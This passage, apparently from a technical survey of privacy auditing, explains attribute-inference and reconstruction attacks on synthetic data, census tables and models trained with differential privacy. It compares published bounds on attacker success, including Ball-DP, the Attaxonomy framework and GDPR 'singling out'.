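### When the reference is wrong

Suppose the reference assigns a 3% chance of a click to a group of people who actually click 6% of the time. An attacker who knows the true rate can guess "real" whenever the displayed label is a click, and will be right two times in three without looking at the model. With enough guesses, the audit would give ε ≈ ln 2, or 0.69, for a model that leaks nothing. A poor reference therefore tends to make the audit overestimate leakage.

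Kalemaj and colleagues prove a corrected bound for this situation. If the total variation distance between the true and estimated label distributions is at most τ for every record, the auditor can replace the trade-off function f(α) with f(α + τ). In their simulations, where the true ε was as high as 4, the corrected bound fell to nearly zero once τ reached 0.01. The attacker guesses on only a small fraction of the records, so an error of one percentage point in the label probabilities could account for all of those guesses. Few references are accurate enough for the correction to be useful.

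They recommend setting τ to zero if the reference is the best model the auditor can train, because an attacker could not then tell the reference's labels from real ones. All the CIFAR-10 and Criteo figures depend on this choice. But the attacker also has the audited model, which may have learned patterns in the population that the reference has not. If an advert became more popular on the second day, the Criteo model would have learned this from thousands of people's clicks, and the attacker could use it to recognise real labels that the model had not memorised.

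An auditor can check for this by playing the same game on second-day records that were not used for training. Their labels cannot have leaked, so any success rate above one half must come from errors in the reference. Developers usually have such records already, because they set some aside to test accuracy.

### Inferring one column from synthetic data

Labels are convenient to audit because every classifier estimates their probabilities. For other columns, auditors usually randomize the secret value instead, as Malek and colleagues did.

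Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, applied this to synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. They took 1,000 real records, chose a target with a unique combination of public columns, and replaced the target's secret bit with a coin flip. They then generated synthetic records from the modified data. The attacker sees the synthetic records and everyone's public columns, but not anyone's secret bit or the program that generated the data.

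The attack treats the synthetic data as a source of slightly inaccurate statistics. If the secret column is sex, for example, the attacker measures what fraction of the married and employed people in the synthetic data are women, then multiplies it by the known number of married and employed people in the real data to estimate how many of those people are women. The attacker makes thousands of such estimates and uses a linear program to give each person a value between 0 and 1 so that the values fit the estimates with the least total error. Finally, the attacker rounds the target's value to 0 or 1.

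The most vulnerable generator was RAP, which adjusts its synthetic records until their statistics match those of the real data. With a million synthetic records, the attack was right 87.4% of the time on US survey data, where the secret was the person's sex, and 94.8% of the time on records of fire department calls. With 100 synthetic records, it was right only about 55% of the time on both. Testing a generator on a small synthetic dataset can therefore greatly understate the risk of releasing a large one.

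Annamalai and colleagues report accuracy, not ε, but we can convert one to the other because the target's bit is a fair coin flip and each of the 500 trials used a fresh run of the generator. Accuracy is therefore limited to e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ = 0, and an accuracy of 94.8% implies an ε of at least about 2.6 with 95% confidence. This bound is not adjusted for 94.8% being the highest of many results. RAP is not presented as differentially private, so the bound does not contradict a stated ε.

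For a private version of RAP with ε = 10, accuracy on the survey data dropped by 38.4 points, to 49%. This result gives no evidence of leakage and so no useful lower bound, although the guarantee alone would allow accuracy of almost 100%.

### Inferring one column from published tables

Statistical agencies often publish a fixed set of counts and no individual records. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) asked how much a few exact counts reveal about one person. They treated a file of individual records from the US Census Bureau as the true population and took samples of roughly 450 people from each of ten large census blocks. They published one count for every four people, such as the number of Hispanic residents of a certain race. The secret was whether the target is Hispanic, a value they replaced with a coin flip for everyone.

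The attacker knows the target's age, sex and race, knows that nobody else in the sample shares all three, and has records of other people from the same blocks. The attack has two stages.

The first checks whether the target's value is certain. The attacker uses a solver to find a set of records that agrees with every published count, then searches for another set that also agrees but gives the target the opposite value. If none exists, the target's value in the first set must be correct.

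If both values are possible, the second stage estimates which is more likely. The attacker builds 20,000 practice datasets that contain the target with a random secret value, computes the same counts for each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the value from the counts.

Mao and colleagues measured overall success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen Hispanic target above a randomly chosen non-Hispanic one. Random guessing scores 0.5. DeSIA scored 0.75, while the best of the earlier attacks, which try to reconstruct the whole dataset, scored 0.64. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, DeSIA identified 14% of the Hispanic targets. When Mao and colleagues excluded the people whose value the first stage had proved, the AUC was 0.67 and the attack still identified 6%.

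A true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to an ε of ln 140, or about 4.9, but that number has little meaning here because exact counts contain no randomness and have no finite ε. The first stage confirms this whenever it proves someone's value. The experiment shows that publishing only a few totals is not enough to protect people. It does not test a differential privacy guarantee or attack the published 2020 census, whose counts contain noise.

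Mao and colleagues also added Laplace noise to the counts. DeSIA became less accurate but still beat the earlier attacks, even with a lot of noise. They report only the average AUC over three noisy releases for these tests. To check whether the noise provides the stated ε, an auditor would have to add up the privacy loss over all the counts that depend on the target's value and compare the total with error rates from many more releases.

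Making the whole column random gives a clean baseline, but it also changes what the tables reveal. In a real block where 3% of residents are Hispanic, many counts of Hispanic residents would be zero, and each zero would reveal that nobody in that group is Hispanic, as with the bags that contain no purchases. Such zeros are much rarer when a coin flip decides whether each resident is Hispanic. Annamalai and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising only the target's value.

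## Approximate reconstruction and how close is too close

An attacker who infers a diagnosis is either right or wrong, but one who reconstructs a photograph can also come close. A slightly blurred copy of someone's face may identify them as well as the original does. Many systems store photographs and text as vectors of numbers, and a vector near the original may represent almost the same content. Experiments in which the attacker picks the target from a shortlist don't measure partial success. According to *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, they may also overstate the threat, because real attackers are unlikely to have such a list.

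### The error measure and the tolerance

A limit on how closely an attacker can reconstruct a record requires a measure of error. The most common is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in two records, such as the pixels of two images. MSE can understate or overstate how much an attacker has learned. If an attacker recovers a photograph perfectly except that it is much too dark, the MSE is high even though the person is still recognisable. If the attacker answers with the average of thousands of faces, the MSE may be low even though the answer reveals nothing about the target.

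Reconstruction robustness also requires a tolerance η. A wider tolerance raises both the baseline κ and the limit 1 − f(κ). Suppose the hidden value is a patient's age, with all ages from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the mechanism has μ = 1 under substitute adjacency.

| Tolerance | Blind guess succeeds | Limit for any attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 year | 2% | 15% |
| ±5 years | 10% | 39% |
| ±20 years | 40% | 77% |

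The right row depends on the harm. An insurer that sets premiums by ten-year age bands might be satisfied with ±5 years, while someone matching the record to a public register might need the exact year. For photographs, any single tolerance is arbitrary because the harm grows gradually as the copy improves. A developer can instead ask how large the attacker's average error must be.

### Early limits on mean squared error

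Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, treated reconstruction as a problem of statistical estimation. (This is a different paper from the one that used Fano's inequality.) The record is an unknown quantity, and the attacker estimates it from one noisy observation, the trained model. Suppose a record consists of d numbers, the i-th of which can vary over a range of width wᵢ. If the mechanism is (2, ε)-RDP, then

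MSE ≥ (w₁² + … + w_d²) / (4d(e^ε − 1)).

For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the MSE is at least 391, a root-mean-square error of almost 20 years. The formula also holds for pure differential privacy, where a membership attacker can be right 88% of the time at ε = 2. Guo and colleagues concluded that a guarantee too weak to prevent membership inference can still prevent accurate reconstruction of a value.

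However, this formula covers only unbiased attackers, whose guesses average to the true value over the mechanism's noise, whatever that value is. Most sensible attackers are biased. Someone who knows that most of a ward's patients are elderly will shift guesses based on noisy evidence towards old age. In the example with μ = 1, the Rényi ε is 1 and the formula gives an RMS error of at least 38 years. An attacker who ignores the model and always answers 50 has an RMS error of only 29 years.

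Guo and colleagues also proved a version for biased attackers. It adds the squared bias, and its first term is smaller if the attacker's average guess responds only weakly to the true value. For an attacker who always answers 50, the first term is zero. But a developer can't calculate either term without knowing how the attack works, so only the unbiased version is usable in advance.

Guo and colleagues marked an MSE of 1 as "perfect privacy" for images whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Bourne and Allison point out that a plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 never has an MSE above 0.25, so an attacker could get an error far below the "perfect privacy" level without looking at the model.

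The formula's lower bound on error can also be far too low. Suppose a mechanism releases a patient's age plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 years. An attacker who reports the released number is unbiased and has an RMS error of 20 years. The Rényi ε is 25, and at that value the formula's lower bound is less than a thousandth of a year.

Guo and colleagues' second limit fixes this problem. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitively the distribution of outputs responds to a small change in the record, and it gives exactly 20 years in this example. Developers can calculate it separately for each person to see who is most exposed, but they have to keep the results secret because those values depend on the data. The usable form of the limit still applies only to unbiased attackers. When Guo and colleagues tested the reconstruction attack by Balle and colleagues,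 they found that its error on some images was lower than the Fisher limit allows, and they attributed this to bias.

### From average to extreme error

*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024, later retitled *From Mean to Extreme*) studies an attacker who knows how many numbers a record contains but nothing about their values. The attacker can choose the model's architecture and loss function, as a malicious participant in federated learning might.

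The attacker replaces the model with a weighted sum of the N pixels and uses that sum as the loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is the image itself, so without privacy the attacker can read it directly. Under DP-SGD with clipping bound C and noise multiplier σ, the attacker gets a clipped and noisy copy instead. If clipping multiplies the image by a factor β, the attack's expected error is

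E[MSE] = C²σ² + (1 − β)² · (average squared pixel value),

which is at least C²σ². If the attacker can average T noisy copies of the same image, the noise term falls to C²σ²/T.

A single attempt may do much better than average, so Ziller and colleagues also calculated the distribution of the error. Without clipping, N·MSE/(C²σ²) follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. The chance that the error is less than half its expected value is 52% for a single number, about 0.1% for a record of 50 numbers, and practically zero for a photograph. The average therefore describes this attack well for images, but assessing the risk to a single value, such as a patient's age, requires the whole distribution.

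These formulas describe one attack and do not bound the error of others. With C = σ = 1 and 1,000 pixels, they give an expected MSE of at least 1. But if the image's norm is at most C, so that it is not clipped, an attacker who always answers with a black image has an MSE of at most C²/N, or 0.001. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with prior knowledge could do much better, for instance by using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They recommend always reporting their figures alongside worst-case bounds.

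MSE is even harder to interpret because it depends on the clipping bound C. Raising C from 1 to 10 multiplies the noise term by 100, but the worst-case limit on the success rate of an attacker with ten candidates stays at 38.9%. Ziller and colleagues therefore also analysed normalised cross-correlation, which ignores brightness and contrast. They show that its expected value for their attack is at most 1/√(1 + Nσ²), or about 0.03 in this example. A perfect match would score 1.

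### Limiting error through information

Bourne and Allison derived a limit on average error that also covers biased attackers. They divide the attacker's RMS error by that of the best blind guess, which under squared error is the average record. A ratio of 1 means training revealed nothing useful. In a dataset of faces, the average face always has a ratio of 1, however low its MSE, so it doesn't count as a successful reconstruction.

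Their argument has three steps.

1. Limit the information I that training reveals about the record, in bits, to an attacker who knows all the other records. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, each step adds at most the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions from the blow-up analysis, one with the target and one without. With full batches, the total is at most μ²/2 in natural units, or 0.72 bits at μ = 1.
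2. Measure how uncertain the attacker was beforehand, using the differential entropy h of the population. Entropy is higher when records are more spread out and harder to predict.
3. Use rate-distortion theory, which gives the lowest average error that any estimate can have if it contains only I bits about its target. For records of m numbers with total variance V,

ratio² ≥ (m / (2πe·V)) · 2^(2(h − I)/m).

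For one normally distributed number, this simplifies to ratio ≥ 2^(−I), so each leaked bit can halve the error. At 0.72 bits, the ratio is at least 0.61. Differential entropy is not defined for discrete values such as pixels, so the proof adds a little Gaussian noise to them and later subtracts its effect. Training never uses this noise.

Nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of images with thousands of pixels from an ordinary sample. Bourne and Allison therefore rotate the data and divide it into small blocks, whose entropy they can estimate with 95% confidence. Because they can't determine which blocks the leaked bits describe, they assume that all the leaked bits could help reconstruct every block.

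An analyst can also replace the pixels with other features. Bourne and Allison used LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal activations and is designed to reflect how similar they look to people. The information limit stays the same, because an attacker cannot gain information about a record by describing it differently. The analyst only has to recalculate the entropy and the blind guess's error. The same method works for one region of an image or one column of a table.

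At ε = 8, the guaranteed pixel ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNette (photographs from ten ImageNet classes). For CelebA at ε = 16, the guaranteed ratios were 0.513 for pixels and 0.588 for LPIPS, and the model's accuracy was 96.1%, one point below that of a model trained without differential privacy. Part of the shortfall from 1 arises because real images are not normally distributed and the estimates include safety margins. Even if training revealed nothing, the method would guarantee pixel ratios of only 0.87 to 0.91.

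A pixel ratio of 0.513 would still let an attacker recover up to 74% of the variance in the pixels. The recovered variance might be mostly background and lighting, or it might be enough to recognise someone. LPIPS is closer to human perception, but it measures visual similarity, not whether a face is identifiable.

To test how loose the limit is, Bourne and Allison imagined a mechanism that leaks the same number of bits in the most useful form, by publishing which of several representative images is closest to the target. They also corrected the limit to count only the information actually leaked about each block. This correction raised the guaranteed ratio by 0.10 to 0.33 and left a gap of at most 0.03 to the imagined mechanism. The third step is therefore nearly exact, while the treatment of blocks makes the limit much looser. Attacks on DP-SGD had still higher errors, partly because the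 bits it leaks are less useful for reconstruction.

Like RAD, the ratio is a population average, so it would still be 0.995 if a mechanism completely exposed one typical person in a hundred and revealed nothing about anyone else. Some individual targets in Bourne and Allison's experiments had errors below the limit, which does not contradict it.

The proof also assumes that records are independent draws from one population. Normalising the images with an average computed from the training set, or removing duplicates, violates this assumption. A developer who tries ten training settings on the protected records has to count the leakage from all ten runs if the attacker might see them. The proof covers an attacker who knows the population but nothing specific about the target, such as the public columns of a patient's record. Bourne and Allison leave attackers who have such information to future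 work.

### Protecting only nearby records

The limits so far assume a mechanism that hides any change to a record. In *Ball Differential Privacy*, Margaryan and Gupta (2026) change this guarantee. They argue that, to prevent accurate reconstruction, the mechanism only has to make a record hard to distinguish from similar ones.

A mechanism satisfies (r, ε, δ)-Ball-DP if the usual (ε, δ) inequality holds for every two datasets that differ in one record, where the two versions of that record have the same label and vectors at most r apart. This is substitute adjacency with a limit on the size of the change. Under metric differential privacy, an older definition, the guarantee instead weakens gradually as records get further apart. *Non-Asymptotic Lower Bounds For Training Data Reconstruction* (Mukherjee, 2023) derives lower bounds on reconstruction error for both standard and metric differential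 privacy and extends the metric version to DP-SGD.

Margaryan and Gupta apply Ball-DP to simple classifiers trained on vectors from a public neural network. The developer finds the parameters that minimise the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, then adds Gaussian noise to them once. The required noise depends on how far one record can move the minimum:

1. Suppose that moving a record by a distance r changes its gradient by at most L·r. The average gradient over n records then changes by at most L·r/n.
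2. The loss is convex and the penalty has strength λ, so the total curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction.
3. A change of L·r/n in the gradient can therefore move the minimum by at most L·r/(λn).

The noise is proportional to the distance r. Standard differential privacy has to allow for the largest possible distance between two vectors, which is 2B if no vector is longer than B.

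In Margaryan and Gupta's main experiments, the classifier learns one typical vector for each class and assigns new records to the class with the nearest vector. They set r to the median distance between training records with the same label. They audited the models with an attacker who knows every record except the target and has ten equally likely candidates for it. All ten have the same label and lie within r of a public reference record. The attacker computes the model that each candidate would produce without noise and picks the candidate whose model is closest to the released one. Because the noise is Gaussian, this is the most likely candidate, so no attacker with the same information can do better.

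The table shows results for ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The first two datasets contain news articles and banking queries, Emotion contains short texts labelled by emotion, IMDb contains film reviews and TREC-6 contains questions. Each attack rate comes from 400 trials.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Ball-DP | Attack success, standard | Attack success, Ball-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85.6% | 86.2% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
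| BANKING77 | 27.1% | 63.6% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 73.7% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| Emotion | 24.6% | 30.1% | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| IMDb | 56.3% | 62.1% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| MNIST | 78.4% | 83.6% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| TREC-6 | 20.4% | 25.0% | 8.5% | 9.5% |

Accuracy rose by between 0.57 and 36.47 percentage points. One passage in the paper gives smaller gains, which don't match its table. The attack succeeded slightly more often under Ball-DP on six of the seven datasets, but most of these differences are within the margin of error. At ε = 8, it succeeded more often on all seven, by up to 10 points. The standard model's noise was calibrated differently in the two experiments, so its accuracy and attack rate in each row don't come from exactly the same model.

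At ε = 2, the theoretical limit on the attack's success is 20.2% for any radius r. A smaller r reduces the noise and the largest possible difference between models by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A developer could therefore choose a tiny radius, add almost no noise and still report the 20.2% limit. That limit means little unless the developer also shows that records within r of each other differ in ways that matter.

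Because r is the median distance between records with the same label, half of those pairs are farther apart than r, and the ε = 2 guarantee does not cover them. The noise still partly hides larger changes. At a distance of 5r, the same noise gives an ε of about 12.6. Margaryan and Gupta's rule, which multiplies ε by the ratio of the distances, would give 10, but it relies on an older noise formula that is not valid for large ε. An attacker choosing between two equally likely vectors could be right at most 59% of the time if they were r apart, and at most 87% of the time if they were 5r apart. The attacker may therefore learn roughly where the record lies but not exactly which record it is.

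Even when Margaryan and Gupta raised r to protect 95% of same-label pairs, accuracy was 0.47 to 25.07 points higher than with the standard noise.

Ball-DP gives no guarantee for changes of label, however large r is, because its distance measure treats records with different labels as infinitely far apart. If a hospital's classifier predicts diagnoses, the guarantee would cover small changes to a patient's scan but not a change from diabetes to HIV. Label differential privacy, by contrast, protects only the label. Margaryan and Gupta have not yet extended their method to DP-SGD or to neural networks trained from scratch.

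### Which question each limit answers

| Limit | What it restricts | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction robustness, 1 − f(κ) | How often the error is within a chosen tolerance | All, if κ reflects what they know |
| Guo and colleagues | Average squared error | Unbiased attackers, in the usable form |
| Ziller and colleagues | Average error and its distribution | One attack without prior knowledge |
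| Bourne and Allison | Average error relative to a blind guess | All who know only the population and the other records |
| Margaryan and Gupta | How often the attacker identifies a record among similar ones | All, if the candidates lie within the ball |

Limits on success at each tolerance also imply a limit on average error, because

E[error²] = ∫ 2η · P[error > η] dη.

For the patient's age at μ = 1, inserting 1 − f(κ) for each tolerance gives a lower bound of 16.8 years on the attacker's RMS error. The information limit gives a lower bound of 14.7 years. Both bounds hold for any attacker who initially considers all ages equally likely, so a developer can use the higher one. For a particular mechanism, even the higher bound can be far below the best attacker's actual error. If the hospital releases the age plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 years, which also has μ = 1,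 the best attacker's error is about 27.7 years, only slightly below the 28.9 years from guessing without the release.

For photographs, the first calculation requires the probability that a blind guess comes within each possible distance of the target, which is hard to establish in thousands of dimensions. Bourne and Allison's entropy estimate doesn't require that probability and has a stated confidence level. For a diagnosis, an average error is meaningless because HIV is not numerically closer to diabetes than to hepatitis, so the tolerance should be zero and 1 − f(κ) is the appropriate limit.

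## Attackers who do not know the rest of the dataset

Most of the limits so far cover an informed attacker, who knows every record except the target's. Few real attackers know that much, so these limits may be far higher than what they could achieve. The mechanism determines how much lower the limit could be for a less informed attacker.

In the earlier example, a hospital counts how many of its 10,000 patients have a condition that half the population has. If it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, an informed attacker who knows the status of the other 9,999 patients can subtract them from the count and guess the target's status correctly 69% of the time. An attacker who knows only the population rate is right only 50.4% of the time. Nearly all of the protection against this second attacker comes from uncertainty about the number of other patients with the condition, which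 has a standard deviation of about 50, compared with 1 for the noise.

Now suppose the hospital publishes each patient's status separately, using randomised response at ε = 1. Both attackers are right 73% of the time, because other patients' records don't affect the target's report. A limit that depends only on ε and the baseline must also hold for this mechanism, so it cannot be below 73% for the less informed attacker. Any lower limit has to use more information about the mechanism.

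### What can vary in an attack

*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks using three roles. A crafter sets up the dataset and the target, an attacker tries to learn something, and an evaluator measures the result.

| Role | What can vary | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Dataset | Chosen as a worst case, or drawn from a population |
| Crafter | Unit of privacy | A group, a person or a single event |
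| Crafter | Target | Chosen, or drawn at random |
| Attacker | Access to the mechanism | Alters its intermediate steps, sees them, sees the output, sends queries, or has no access |
| Attacker | Knowledge of the population | Its distribution, a sample, an approximation, or only the types of column |
| Attacker | Knowledge of the dataset | Chosen rows or columns, random ones, or none |
| Attacker | Goal | Membership inference, attribute inference, singling out or reconstruction |
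| Evaluator | Baseline | Often the same attacker without the mechanism's output |
| Evaluator | Measure of success | For example, an exact match or mean squared error |

The attacker's knowledge of the target can come from two rows of this table. Population statistics provide a prior, and known columns narrow that prior.

Cummings and colleagues applied the taxonomy to a release by Israel's Ministry of Health. In February 2024 the ministry published synthetic records based on about 166,000 births from 2014, with a total ε of 9.98. Each record gives the birth month, the mother's age, the number of children she has had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. Israel's four health organisations hold complete records for their own members and might try to reconstruct the remaining records. A chain of baby shops may know a child's sex and birth date from purchases and might want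 to infer how many children the mother has, while a curious neighbour has no records.

None of these attackers knows all the records except one. The designers had kept ε below 10 partly because earlier releases in other fields had used similar values. Cummings and colleagues argue that the designers would have learned what ε = 9.98 meant for the people in the data by testing or analysing specific attacks.

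They then derived limits for the neighbour, who knows the population distribution and sees the output. With pure ε-differential privacy, the neighbour's guess matches a randomly chosen record with probability at most κe^ε. This equals Balle and colleagues' early limit for an informed attacker, because the proof averages that limit over the possible values of the other records. If matching any record in the dataset counts as a success, the limit is n times higher. Some increase is unavoidable, since one guess has n chances to match.

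Neither limit is very informative for the Israeli release. At ε = 9.98, e^ε is about 21,600, so the first limit is below 100% only if a blind guess succeeds less than once in 21,600 attempts. The second is below 100% only if a blind guess succeeds less than once in 3.6 billion. A baby's birth month has only twelve possible values, so neither limit rules out that the neighbour could infer it almost every time.

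### A limit for many targets at once

*Beyond the Worst Case* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*) considers an attacker who targets n people in the same dataset. A separate prior for each target describes what the attacker knows about that person. The attacker does not know the targets' records but knows all the others, and may have chosen them. After seeing the output, the attacker submits a list of guesses, and the evaluator counts how many targets they hit. The test for a hit can be an exact match or something looser, such as an age within five years, as long as it applies to one person at a time.

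Let p_i be the probability that the guesses would hit a fresh record drawn from target i's prior. Under substitute adjacency with δ = 0, define

β_i = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p_i).

The theorem is that, for any output, the attacker's chance of hitting at least v targets is at most the chance of getting at least v heads from n independent coins that land heads with probabilities β_1, …, β_n. The formula for β_i means that seeing the output can multiply the odds of a hit, p_i/(1 − p_i), by at most e^ε. The proof has three steps.

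1. Fix the output, the guesses based on it, and the records of all the targets before target i.
2. By Bayes' rule, the output multiplies the odds of hitting target i by its probability if the guess is right, divided by its probability if the guess is wrong. These two cases differ by a substitution of one record, so the ratio is at most e^ε.
3. The attacker therefore hits target i with probability at most β_i, whatever happened with the earlier targets. Adding the targets one at a time gives the result for the total.

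Step 2 requires the targets' records to be independent. If two targets are sisters and the secret is an inherited disease, one sister having it makes the other more likely to have it, so the output may reveal the disease through both records.

The first step gives the attacker the earlier targets' true records, and the limit on target i stays the same. So not knowing the other targets does not lower β_i. The theorem instead adds a limit on the total, since an attacker with many targets is unlikely to do much better than average.

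In one experiment, Swanberg and colleagues generated 100 artificial people from a statistical model of US survey data and published noisy counts of how many shared each combination of three attributes, at ε = 1. The attacker knew every column except sex. Guessing sex from the other columns was right 56% of the time, so the odds were 1.27. Multiplying those odds by e gives 3.46, or a β of 78%. 95% of the time, 100 coins with that bias give at most 84 heads. Swanberg and colleagues report the same limit, and their attack got 65 right.

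They attribute such gaps mainly to weak attacks. That may be true, but these counts also combine many people's data, like the hospital's count, and the theorem cannot account for that. The theorem is exact for randomised response, provided that no value is more than e^ε times as likely as another beforehand.

### How the limit compares with earlier ones

Balle and colleagues use the success rate of the best blind guess as the baseline for every attack, while Swanberg and colleagues' theorem uses the prior probability of the guess the attacker makes. Suppose a patient has diabetes, HIV or hepatitis with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At ε = 1, an attacker who names diabetes is right with probability at most 73%, one who names HIV at most 54%, and one who names hepatitis at most 40%. Using a separate baseline for each guess addresses the objection by Cohen and colleagues that a single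 baseline can hide the successful reconstruction of an unusual record. For Gaussian noise, however, the version of the theorem that is easiest to compute uses the best blind guess as the baseline and adds a term for δ.

That version can still be lower than the unified bound, 1 − f(κ). With one target, ten equally likely candidates and μ = 1 under substitute adjacency, it gives 33% at the most favourable ε, while the unified bound gives 39%. The six-percentage-point difference comes from comparing the candidates with each other instead of with a stand-in. It does not come from assuming a weaker attacker, since both bounds hold for an informed one.

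Swanberg and colleagues also compare the range of attacks that different bounds cover. Their proof extends a one-run membership audit by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski. Their table also includes work by Cherubin and colleagues on DP-SGD and by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri on auditing f-DP in one run.

| Bound | Unequal priors | Goals covered | Several targets | Approximate success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
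| Balle and colleagues | Yes | All three | No | Yes |
| Hayes and colleagues | Yes | All three | No | Yes |
| Steinke and colleagues | Yes | Membership | Yes | No |
| Cherubin and colleagues | No | Membership, attributes | Yes | No |
| Cummings and colleagues | Yes | All three | No | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | No | Membership | Yes | No |
| Swanberg and colleagues | Yes | All three | Yes | Yes |

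"All three" means membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. The table compares scope, so a "yes" does not imply a tight bound. It also has no column for how much the attacker knows about other people's records.

The theorem guarantees little protection against attackers who can already guess well. Swanberg and colleagues modelled nine-digit passwords, assuming that a few are extremely popular. At ε = 1, the limit on the normalised advantage, (success − κ)/(1 − κ), is far below 0.05 for a typical password but 0.24 for the most common one. Those figures imply that about 18% of people use the most common password, and that an attacker who guesses it could be right up to 38% of the time. The guarantee is also weak against attackers who infer a single column. In the survey data, the 95% limit at ε = 1 was at least 80 correct answers out of 100 for most columns.

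### Singling out someone in an unknown dataset

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, and it names "singling out" as one way of identifying a person. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) turns this idea into a mathematical test. In this test, the dataset is a random sample of n people. The attacker knows the population and the mechanism's output but none of the records, and tries to write a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset.

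Isolating a person once does not prove a leak, because it can happen by chance. In a dataset of 365 random Americans, the description "born on March 15th" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out that a rule against isolating anyone would therefore forbid every mechanism, including one that publishes nothing.

Cohen and Nissim solve this by considering how specific the description is. Its weight w is the probability that it fits a random member of the population. Without the output, a description of weight w isolates someone with probability

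n·w·(1 − w)^(n−1),

which is highest at w = 1/n. "A vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on March 15th" has a tiny weight. If an attacker can isolate people with such descriptions even 10% of the time, the output must be helping. A mechanism is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can do this with more than a negligible probability.

Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy provides this security and found that k-anonymity does not. K-anonymity makes each published record identical to at least k − 1 others, but an attacker can use the published groups to write a very specific description that isolates someone about 37% of the time. An EU advisory body had instead concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk while differential privacy "may not".

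### Why the weaker attacker has the larger bound

Kulynych and colleagues found that the published bound for predicate singling out, n(e^ε·w + δ), is higher than their own bound of 1 − f(w) for an informed attacker who has to describe the one unknown person. One would expect the bound for predicate singling out to be lower, because its attacker is less informed, and an informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can.

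For a description that fits one person in 5,000, a dataset of 500 people, and Gaussian noise with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the published bound allows the less informed attacker to succeed up to 28% of the time, while the informed attacker's limit is 0.05%. At ε = 10, the informed attacker's limit is only about 6%, but the published bound exceeds 100% at a much smaller ε.

Most of the difference comes from the attackers' tasks. The less informed attacker may single out any of the 500 people, whereas the informed attacker has only one target. Even if the mechanism publishes nothing, the first attacker succeeds 9% of the time and the second 0.02%. The limit for any one person is 0.05% for both attackers, and adding it up over 500 people gives 27%. The result therefore does not mean that knowing less helps an attacker.

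Kulynych and colleagues suggest that loose steps in the derivation also contribute. They replaced (ε, δ) with the full trade-off curve, which gives n(1 − f(w)), but this made almost no difference. Both versions add up a worst-case probability for each of the n people, as if one description could be the most revealing for everyone at once, and the sum can exceed 100%.

Swanberg and colleagues' theorem confirms that the published bound is loose when δ = 0. Treat all n people as targets and count a hit whenever the description fits. The attacker can isolate someone only by getting at least one hit, so

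success ≤ 1 − (1 − β)^n, where β = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/w).

This can never exceed 100%. For 500 people and w = 1/5,000, it gives 63% at ε = 2.3, where the published bound reaches 100%. At ε = 1, it gives 24% and the published bound gives 27%. So the derivation explains why the published bound becomes useless so quickly as ε grows, but at low ε nearly all of the difference from the informed attacker's limit comes from the task.

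### Should a guarantee assume a weaker attacker?

The main argument for considering weaker attackers is that doing so helps developers choose ε. At ε = 10, the worst-case limit on membership inference is too close to 100% to guide that choice. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest ε that keeps the normalised advantage below 0.05, at δ = 10⁻⁵. It is 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for names in a collection of company emails, where the surrounding text helps the attacker guess, and 0.25 for the passwords. A developer who knows which kind of secret the data contains can use these figures, whereas a rule such as "ε below 10" would be too strict for the nine-digit number and much too lax for the passwords.

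Kulynych and colleagues defend assuming an informed attacker because a limit on this attacker's success also covers every weaker attacker, including people who plant records in the dataset and those who learn more later. Suppose a developer chooses ε = 17.8 to protect a random nine-digit number, and a later data breach reveals the first five digits. The attacker now has 10,000 candidates instead of a billion, and the limit on their chance of success rises from 5% to 99.98%. The developer cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

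An attacker's knowledge of other people's records grows in the same way. Israel's statistics office publishes exact totals for births each year, approved researchers export further results, and a leak from one health organisation would expose the records of all its members. Security against predicate singling out can fail when an attacker combines several releases. Cohen and Nissim describe two mechanisms that are each secure alone. One publishes an encryption key derived from part of the dataset, and the other publishes a person's record encrypted with that key. Anyone who has both outputs can read the record. They also show that a modest number of exact counts, each harmless alone, can together isolate someone almost every time.

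A guarantee that holds only on average over datasets can also leave a person unprotected in a particular dataset. Cummings and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that publishes one person's full record if everybody else's record consists entirely of zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. A random dataset practically never has this form, so an attacker who knows only the population gains almost nothing. But if the real dataset does have it, the person's record becomes public. Since this mechanism is not differentially private, the example is a reason not to replace differential privacy with an average-case definition. It doesn't rule out calculating what a weaker attacker could do against a mechanism that already satisfies differential privacy.

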